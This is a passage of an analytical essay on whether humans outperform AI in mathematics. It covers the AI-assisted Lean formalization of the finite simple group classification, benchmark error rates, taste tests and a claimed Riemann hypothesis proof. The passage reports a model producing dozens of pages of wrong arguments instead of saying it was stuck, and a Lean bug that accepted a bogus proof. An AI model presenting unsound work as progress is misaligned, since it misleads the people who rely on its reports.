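Mathematicians firmly believe many unproved statements. Most experts think, for example, that P ≠ NP, which means that no quick algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI for Mathematics* that people reach such beliefs by imagining both possibilities. If P equalled NP, many strange consequences would follow, whereas P ≠ NP fits most of what they already believe about computation. This method is sensible but fallible, and experts were also confident in Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Measuring how often such beliefs are right would require a long list of conjectures, with the probabilities that experts gave them before they were settled.

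Published proofs leave a clearer record, and in October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished checking by computer the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. A cube, for example, can be turned in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, and these turns form a group. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

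Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the 1986 proof depended on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say on their project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that they proved it another way.

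The classification had run into trouble before. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, mathematicians then found parts missing and filled a key gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Gorenstein's announcement was two decades early, and a false step remained in the proof for four decades, but the experts were right about the theorem.

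The way mathematicians test their intuitions may explain this. In a comment on Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), Will Sawin wrote that they start with an untrustworthy intuition and convert it into more and more trustworthy forms. They put it into words, explain it to a collaborator, try calculations, write a draft and show it to experts, and each stage can catch mistakes that the earlier ones missed. People who work this way have reasons to believe a theorem beyond the written steps, so the theorem can survive when a step fails. The classification is only one case, though, and the experts may have been lucky.

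Machines also found errors in this case that people had missed, but largely because Lean rejects a false step whether or not the agent suspects it. The case doesn't show how well machines judge proofs without Lean.

### How often are machines wrong?

In an April 2026 talk, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, Daniel Litt described using AI to improve a paper on the geometry of cubic threefolds, a kind of three-dimensional shape. He and two co-authors worked out a conjecture from examples and asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove it. The model returned an essentially correct proof that combined several obscure facts. Many similar attempts failed, however. Instead of detecting its errors and reporting that it was stuck, the AI produced "dozens of pages of incorrect arguments", which were difficult and unpleasant to sort through.

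Litt's account is that of one mathematician, and the models have improved since April. OpenAI's October release allows a rough comparison with the classification. Under 5% of the release's results needed withdrawal or repair in the first four days, while Axiom's 34 serious departures came from more than 500 articles, a rate of under 7%. The classification was checked more thoroughly, because Axiom's agents had to prove every step of it in Lean, whereas OpenAI's readers had only had time for a first look.

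A bigger and more careful study covers much easier material. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. To measure consistency, they had each model answer every question six times and used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. By this stricter measure, the top five averaged 86%.

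The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had a perfect score on about

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of the families. It actually managed 92.4%, because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. That makes the model more predictable, but it also means that the model could not catch most of its errors by answering again and comparing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts.

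This exam does not show that people are more reliable. Four people answered one question from each family, without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the human score, and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which lowered the machines' scores. Nobody tested the people for consistency. If a person made errors at random on 9.2% of questions, they would get all 16 answers right for only about one family in five, though people's errors may cluster as the machines' do.

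The details are even less favourable to humans where mathematics is concerned. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. On arithmetic, sorting, following rules and similar tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% by the strict measure, though Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3%. People had the most trouble with these tasks, correctly answering 76% of the candidate questions about them, compared with 84% of those about images.

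None of the questions required a research proof, but small error rates compound in proofs too. An author who gets 99.9% of steps right, with errors occurring at random, will finish a 1,000-step proof without a mistake only 37% of the time. Both people and machines therefore need some way to find mistakes afterwards.

One sign that a system can judge what is true is that it expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. In the exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But the researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a model that always hedged would have appeared to recognise all its errors. Similarly, Anthropic's Siege left half of First Proof's October questions blank, which showed good judgment only if it would have got them wrong.

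In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill, finding faults in other people's work. They took experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and planted a methodological flaw in a copy of each. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version 77.9% of the time. Human checks suggested that about one in seven of the 1,858 pairs was invalid, so a perfect judge might not have scored 100%. But the models also made systematic mistakes. The order of the two versions affected their choices, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A judge of mathematical proofs with the same weakness would accept false arguments written in a confident, familiar style.

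### What formal checking leaves open

Lean removes one kind of error, the step that does not follow, from both human and machine proofs. None of the three proofs withdrawn after OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the cause was a sign error.

Lean itself can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text. That function is outside the kernel, the small core program that makes the final check on proofs. The next version of Lean fixed the bug. Developers can fix such a bug once for everyone, but somebody has to get the statement right for each new theorem.

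Xena uses the same theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem might seem to say that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the result. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement also required c to be less than 0, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no natural number meets that condition and so there would be no cases to check.

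A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes in short statements, but long ones are harder to check. The file that states the classification theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes such as a definition that misses one of the groups, which would have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

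Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of its October results, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author had no reason to think that the results were wrong. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been formally verified.

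Somebody therefore has to compare the code with what people meant. For an old theorem, textbooks give the meaning, and a machine could make the comparison as well as a person. For a new one, the person who posed the question knows best what they meant to ask. This gives people a role in checking, but it doesn't make them better at checking than machines. People also misstate theorems, and the classification papers, for example, left out necessary assumptions.

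### Does scarce time make people choose better?

Psychologists used to describe many human habits of thought as failures of rationality. Mathematicians, for instance, may cling to a method because they have already worked on it for months, or see only the familiar use of a tool. Resource rationality is a more generous standard, under which people are rational if they make the best use of their limited time, memory and attention. A mathematician who abandons a promising problem after a year may be acting rationally by this standard, even if they would have solved it in another week, because they could not have known that and had other problems to work on.

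Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics. People calculate more slowly than computers, get tired and have different limits on memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these limits may be an advantage because they push people to choose their problems judiciously. If so, an AI mathematician with as few limits as possible might not be best. They observe that mathematicians as a community do not generally waste much time on problems that seem out of reach. They leave whether limits help as a question for research and do not claim to have answered it.

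Limited time can give humans an advantage over machines only if machines misuse the extra time they have. A perfectly rational mathematician could always ignore extra time, so having it could not make their choices worse. Machines do sometimes waste effort. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Neon used about 12 times as many tokens (units of text) for its reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with no gain in consistency. But for Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the share of families with a perfect score from 63% to 80.5%.

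Scarcity could still have taught people to choose problems well, because a mathematician who has to live with a bad choice for three years has a strong reason to learn from it. But mathematicians get little practice, since a 40-year career has room for only about 13 such choices. A machine can get far more feedback about what is solvable by attempting thousands of problems and recording which ones it solved. Machines also have limited resources. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, so somebody had to decide that it was worth more than other uses of the same computers.

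Success rates give an estimate of how much money choosing the right problems would save. If failures cost as much as successes, knowing in advance which of OpenAI's October problems the model could solve would have cut the total cost by a factor of almost 11. The factor would have been 34 for Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures and about two for the random recent conjectures. This knowledge is therefore most valuable where success is rare, and it becomes less valuable as machines solve a larger share of the problems they attempt or as attempts get cheaper.

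It is not clear that people have this foresight. The time that mathematicians had spent on First Proof's questions did not reliably predict which ones machines would solve. People who avoid problems that look hopeless also neglect some that are not, as happened with the search for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. Scarcity explains why people need judgment about problems, but there is little evidence so far that it gives them better judgment than machines.

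### Mathematical taste

Choosing well also means choosing problems that matter, an ability mathematicians call taste. In a 1947 essay that Woit quotes, John von Neumann argued that mathematical ideas begin in experience but then develop mainly according to aesthetic standards. He warned that a subject far from its source may split into insignificant branches and become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". He thought that contact with more practical subjects can prevent this, and so can the influence of people with exceptionally good taste. His warning applies even more to machines that can produce hundreds of correct papers in a day.

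Many people expect judgments of taste to remain with humans. Moradifam argues that AI may help to find promising questions, but does not determine what mathematicians should regard as interesting or deep. This might mean that only humans can assign value, which no test of skill could refute. If it is instead a claim about skill, testing it requires a standard of good taste that a machine could meet or fail to meet.

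In a comment on Woit's post, the computer scientist Peter Shor noted that a theorem from one branch of mathematics sometimes turns out to be exactly the tool that another branch needs. He called this almost the only sure sign that a line of research was worthwhile, and suspected that it happens because the people who developed the first branch had good taste. He wondered whether it would keep happening if computers chose the directions of research.

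By Shor's standard, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture reflects well on human taste, because Golod and Shafarevich built their towers of number fields decades before a machine used them to place points in a plane. But such successes are easier to remember than theories that nobody used again, and a fair measure of human taste would count both. Applying the same measure to machines would require them to start theories of their own, and it could take decades to see whether anyone used them.

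It is quicker to ask experts, as Baig, Joren and Benton did in *TASTE* for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

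| | Agreement with the preferred choice |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models Baig and colleagues tested, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within that range.

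The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected for confidence and a clear gap in scores. Before any discussion, researchers who judged the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 77% shows that researchers share some standards in clear cases, but nobody carried out the proposals to test whether their choices lead to better research. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals before the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

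Some of the models' failures look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though their instructions warned against this. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but the other models did not improve consistently.

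Similar tests have produced different results. In *LigBench* (2026), a model chose between pairs of ideas for AI research, and its choices matched those of researchers with doctoral-level expertise 71% to 79% of the time, depending on what they were judging. The pairs came from a random sample, whereas a single model wrote all the proposals in *TASTE*, and proposals by the same author may be harder to tell apart. The gap between 60% and 79% is a reason not to draw conclusions about taste in general from either test.

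The *TASTE* scores do not transfer to mathematics, which has centuries of recorded choices for a model to learn from and clearer ways to tell whether a project succeeded. But Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of this year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored close to chance on *TASTE*, so skill at problems with checkable answers evidently doesn't bring good judgment of research proposals with it. The same could be true of judging mathematical questions, and developers would then have to train that ability separately.

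Machines might be able to judge what is worth doing. In another comment on Woit's post, Daniele Corradetti answered that machines will have good taste but will have to learn it from many mathematicians, as a scale of values that might include simplicity, generality and usefulness. Eric Lehman went further, arguing that a model is trained on far more mathematics than any person can read, so it may be better at identifying what useful ideas had in common before anyone found a use for them. If so, machines could end up with better taste than people.

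The usual answer is that agreeing with past taste is different from having good judgment. A model that had learned from experts' opinions of the unit distance problem would have tried to prove the conjecture. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models anticipate the research a community goes on to do, makes the same distinction. It treats later papers as a record of what people chose, without assuming they chose well, and allows that a proposal nobody pursued could be valuable. *TastyBench* found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations, but it also suggests that citations are a poor measure of taste.

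That answer does not excuse every disagreement. In *IdeaTaste*, experts who did not know the source also compared the AI proposals that matched no later paper with human papers that matched no AI proposal. They considered the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The human papers had an advantage, since they came from projects that had already worked well enough to write up. But other people can check feasibility, so the models did not merely have different preferences.

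Human mathematicians also learn taste from their predecessors, by reading their work and seeing which problems they chose. The best mathematicians then depart from that taste and turn out to be right. To test whether machines can do the same, researchers would need to record cases where a model and the experts disagree about which question matters, then check years later whose choice other mathematicians had built on. The results would be harder to interpret if machines did most of the later work, because their use of a theorem might reflect what is convenient for machines.

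## Are humans better at explaining and understanding mathematics?

Even if machines choose good problems and solve them, somebody still has to make sense of the results. In a 1994 essay, the geometer William Thurston argued that this is what mathematics is for. Bessis quotes him: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If Thurston was right, machines that prove theorems faster than anyone can read them are doing only part of mathematics.

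Mathematicians have not always valued exposition. G. H. Hardy called it "work for second-rate minds", and Bessis jokes that it still counts against people when universities hire. If people explain mathematics better than machines, they have learned to do so without much encouragement.

The argument from communication claims both that people explain mathematics better than machines do and that only people understand it. Either claim could be true without the other, since a brilliant mathematician may teach badly, and a machine that understood nothing might still write a text from which people learn. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 bears on both claims because it came with almost no explanation.

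### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Casey Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, offers an interactive explanation for lay readers, which the model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request. It shows how Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime:

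ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes. Riemann's hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The Riemann hypothesis would limit how far the number of primes can differ from the expected number. A standard formula predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is never more than a fixed multiple of √x log x. A zero with real part 3/4 would cause much larger errors, of around x^(3/4).

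On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page announcement accompanied by Lean code but no paper. The code was 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

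Alpöge started with the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked together in a simpler setting. He steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem, and Claude then supplied much of the argument, including parts that rely on mathematics Alpöge did not know well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

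The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, so Claude had not proved something subtly different. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

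On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), this version proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and passed a full set of checks the following day. Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, which is about four times as long as the compact version because explaining a proof is a different task from shortening it.

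### Why is the theorem true?

Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), lays out the route. In simplified form:

1. Take a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected value. Show that certain combinations of these differences stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is as small as you like, for every x between Y and Y^(3/2). Do this for arbitrarily large Y.
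2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, it would push the combinations over that limit somewhere in those ranges. So there is no such zero.
3. By symmetry, there are no zeros to the left of the line with real part 1/2 either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The difficulty is all in the first step, where the proof uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, or about a thousand when x is a million. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind.

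In the first days, mathematicians could explain why the limit implies the hypothesis, but not why the limit holds. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

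A written version existed, but it was of little help. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the true length was 60,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 24 working years to read it. Trivial detail was another problem. According to Alpöge, Claude's first theorem in the long version opened by noting that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater than 1/2 or less.

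More readable accounts followed within days. Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and extended it to 265 pages the next day. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a shorter one by the end of the month.

| Account | Length | Who or what wrote it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, under Rubinstein's direction | A proof of the main inequality, which it reduces to 13 unproved hypotheses |
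| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Claude, under Adriazola's direction | Proofs of the steps it lists as taken on trust |
| Sernau's readable edition | About 300,000 lines of Lean, with a reading guide | Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude | A full account in ordinary mathematical prose |

Rubinstein's "main inequality" is the upper limit in the first step, so his guide is least complete where readers most need help, though it works through the simplest case in full.

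The table counts against the view that explanation belongs to people. AI drafted much of all three accounts, the first of them within a day, and no person could have written 164 pages about this proof so fast. But people decided what to cover, and none of the accounts explains the whole proof. Two weeks is also very little time, and Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Mathematicians still wanted to hear from an expert in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk.

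Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof published with it. A readable account published with a correct formal proof can therefore explain a different argument, which might contain mistakes.

### The right proof

After a proof has been generated and verified, it still has to be explained, refereed and published, which Terence Tao calls digestion. The last stage of digestion is canonicalization, when a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians find the result's natural level of generality, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI learned mathematics from theories that people had rebuilt in this way over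 centuries.

The stages now run at very different speeds. Tao mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs on the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and some of the people who submitted one said they were not qualified to check it. He suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that rule, the Riemann proof was not ready for a journal in November, because Alpöge could not yet have given such a talk.

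On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluids without friction, which had a proof that people can read. Next came a Navier–Stokes result with a readable but incomplete written proof, and the Riemann hypothesis came last. Alpöge had worked on all three with a great deal of help from AI, so the order cannot reflect a difference between human and machine provers. It may just reflect how long people had spent rewriting what the machines produced. Before Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released earlier results on fluids in September, they spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form.

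An undigested proof can also do harm. A few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so they had little to gain from a solution. The problem was valuable mainly because of the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it.

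Human mathematicians can cause the same trouble. After leaving academia, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would work it out, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone's reason to do so.

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav took this worry to its limit by imagining an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. He argued that it would ruin mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, draw on Rav and conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They add that a proof can be valuable without being correct. Kempe's false proof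 of the four-colour theorem, for example, introduced a technique that later, correct proofs still use.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that their conclusion is too strong. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became unconditional theorems on 20 November, before anyone could explain the proof. The proof therefore contributed to mathematics even without an explanation, but most open problems don't have so many results that depend on them, and an unexplained yes or no would be worth much less.

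### Who explains better?

Tao calls AI's record at writing proofs "decidedly mixed." Its spelling and grammar are nearly flawless, but it often spends too long on trivial steps and rushes the new ones. It also tends to leave out the overview that helps readers decide whether to keep reading. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology before a messy calculation, and these show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he came to seek them out.

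People may explain mathematics even better in conversation than in writing. In September Buckmaster explained the ideas behind the new fluid results over the phone, and Tao (2026) called this "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from one phone call between two experts.

However, mathematicians set a lower standard for explanation than this comparison suggests. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, complained that mathematicians routinely write papers in a style that seems designed to hide how they found their ideas. Mathematicians also skip steps and tell readers to fill them in. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that a language model will supply such steps on request, in a form that people can read and a computer can check. Readers of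 a printed paper can ask its author for the missing steps but may not get a reply.

Ganesalingam and Gowers built a program that solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance. In one example, it proved that if a function is continuous, the points it sends into an open set form an open set. Its proofs contained phrases such as "We would like to find" and ended with "we are done". To test the style, they had readers compare its proofs with proofs by students.

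This experiment was an early attempt at the kind of comparison that the communication argument needs, but it tested whether people could tell the program's writing from a person's, not what they learned from it. Existing programs could already solve the problems, so the novelty was the prose. Ganesalingam and Gowers believed that their program could write like a mathematician only because it closely imitated how mathematicians think. Language models now write fluent proofs of much harder theorems without being programmed to follow human steps, so a human style is weak evidence of human-like thinking.

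More recently, in June, First Proof's referees graded solutions without knowing which system had written each one. All the solutions came from machines, so the grades can rank the systems but cannot show whether a mathematician would have explained the same proofs better. The comparison of 11 human and AI papers described earlier did include human work, but neither it nor the June grading measured how much readers learned.

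### Can a machine understand a proof?

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove imagine a conversation in which a computer that has helped to prove the four-colour theorem asks a mathematician to accept it as a colleague. She objects that it might have made a mistake, and it replies that human authors and referees make mistakes too. She objects that nobody can follow its enormous proof, and it points out that hardly anyone can follow some human proofs either. She then objects that it does not understand what it is doing.

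A computer's lack of understanding could mean that insight does not guide its search, or that its proofs give readers no insight. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think the two are probably linked, but mention an exception. An early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by showing that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image. People admire this proof for its elegance, but the program neither searched for elegance nor recognized it. A machine can produce an illuminating proof by accident, so one good explanation is not enough to show that it understands.

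They define understanding in terms of abilities, but there is no fixed list of these, and two people can understand the same theorem while being able to do different things with it. The feeling of understanding does not show that someone understands. If someone claimed to have exactly the right mental picture of a theorem but could not answer a single question about it, we would not believe them.

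A reasonable test would check whether a person or model can use the proof's main idea on another problem, answer questions about why the proof works, and find the fault in a deliberately broken version. The Riemann proof suits this test because no explanation of it existed before 20 November for a model to memorise.

There is already some evidence about the first ability. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, although the result still depended on three published theorems that nobody had formalised as part of it. Since AI did much of the work, this suggests that machines can put the idea to further use before most mathematicians have grasped it, but the new problem was closely related to the old one.

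Something like a test of the third ability began by chance on the day of Alpöge's announcement, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the manuscript. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Around ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he wanted to prove. Finding that step takes more than checking lines one at a time. But people took part throughout and Lean caught many of the errors, so we can't tell from this episode what the models could have done alone.

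There is least evidence for the second ability. A good question about the Riemann proof would be why the chain of theta lifts has to get longer as x grows. A model will always give some answer, and a fluent wrong one may satisfy anyone who doesn't know the subject. A safer test would be to ask the model for predictions, such as which step fails first if the chain has only half as many links, and then work out whether they are right.

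People would have to take the same test, and most number theorists would have failed it in November. Claude might well have done better than Alpöge on the parts of the argument he had not mastered. Even if Claude does not experience understanding, that does not make people better at explaining the proof.

### Unable or untrained?

Machines might explain badly because they lack something people have, or because nobody has trained them hard enough to explain well. Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification, but expects AI to improve at it considerably. The difference in training is large because Lean can score proofs automatically, whereas judging an explanation takes human readers. If training required a million scored attempts, and twenty mathematicians spent a day each on every one, the scoring would take 80,000 working years in total.

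Developers could avoid most of that cost by using another model as the student. One model would explain a proof, a weaker one would try to use it on new problems, and the first would earn a reward when the second succeeded. But models can take in details that would overwhelm a person, so a text that teaches a model might not teach people. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers would have to test the expositions on people from time to time to see whether texts that helped models still helped human readers.

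Models' written reasoning may already contain some of what Tao finds missing from machine writing. He wants authors to describe their false starts, and complains that AI tools are opaque about how they solve problems. But the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof could learn a good deal from the model's written reasoning, including its failed attempts. Companies usually keep such records private, so their absence from published proofs is weak evidence about what models can explain.

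Better training would not remove the whole shortage, because even if machines wrote perfect expositions, mathematicians would have limited time to read them. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof, who also consults for Anthropic, and Slava Gerovitch as imagining AI agents that distill a vast library of machine-made mathematics for people to interpret. That future would have many explanations and few people to read them. People would still be needed as readers, since mathematicians have to understand the work for themselves, but that doesn't make them better than machines at writing explanations.

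Researchers could find out fairly soon whether humans write better mathematical explanations than machines. They could repeat a blind comparison of the two with each generation of models, including some models trained on readers' results. If the human lead disappeared after that training, the present shortage of good machine explanations would have been due to a gap in training. If the lead persisted, it would be the best evidence yet that people know something about one another's minds that machines have trouble learning.

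## Does a person working with a machine do better than the machine alone?

A person can be worse than a machine at every part of mathematics and still improve its results. Suppose a machine solves 60 problems out of 100 and a mathematician solves only ten. If the mathematician's ten include four that the machine couldn't solve, the two together solve 64. People can therefore keep a joint advantage long after they have lost the absolute one. They lose it only when their help no longer improves the machine's results on any problem.

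A mathematician who cannot solve a problem may still be able to give a machine a useful hint. In Timothy Gowers's terms, a five-bit hint narrows 32 possibilities to one. A good hint makes the machine better at the problem itself, whereas a human's comparative advantage only frees some of the machine's time for other work.

### The Solved Axiom

The dialogue that Koberda and Kontorovich published in October 2026 starts from the Solved Axiom, the assumption that an AI alone can solve whatever it can solve with a person's help.

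Whether a machine alone can do everything a human-machine team can do depends on what "can" means. Given unlimited time, a brute-force search would find every proof a team could find, so in that sense the axiom is true of proofs but trivial. It becomes a substantive claim if the team and the machine have the same model, time and computing power. A single problem that teams solve reliably, and that the machine fails to solve in repeated runs, would then refute it. No number of successes could prove it, because it covers every problem, but a long, unsuccessful search for exceptions would be good evidence for it.

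People could make the axiom false just by knowing something the machine doesn't. A mathematician may remember a failed approach that was never published, or know what a colleague meant by a badly worded question. These advantages would disappear if people wrote everything down for the machine, but they rarely do.

Koberda also proposes a broader version, in which the AI explains its work better than any person, chooses better questions and runs its own research programme better than any human team. Even granting this version, Kontorovich expects people to want human experts, and argues roughly as follows:

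1. People who can think deeply lead richer lives.
2. Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply.
3. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.
4. So students will look for human experts, and universities, or whatever replaces them, will hire some.

The third step is the weakest. Kontorovich's evidence is that pupils disliked lessons over Zoom during the pandemic and that free online courses flopped. This suggests that people dislike learning through a screen, even from a human teacher, but it does not show that they would choose an average human teacher over an excellent artificial one. Koberda objects that an AI might become better company than any person, and worries that universities could close their mathematics departments before anyone noticed what they had lost.

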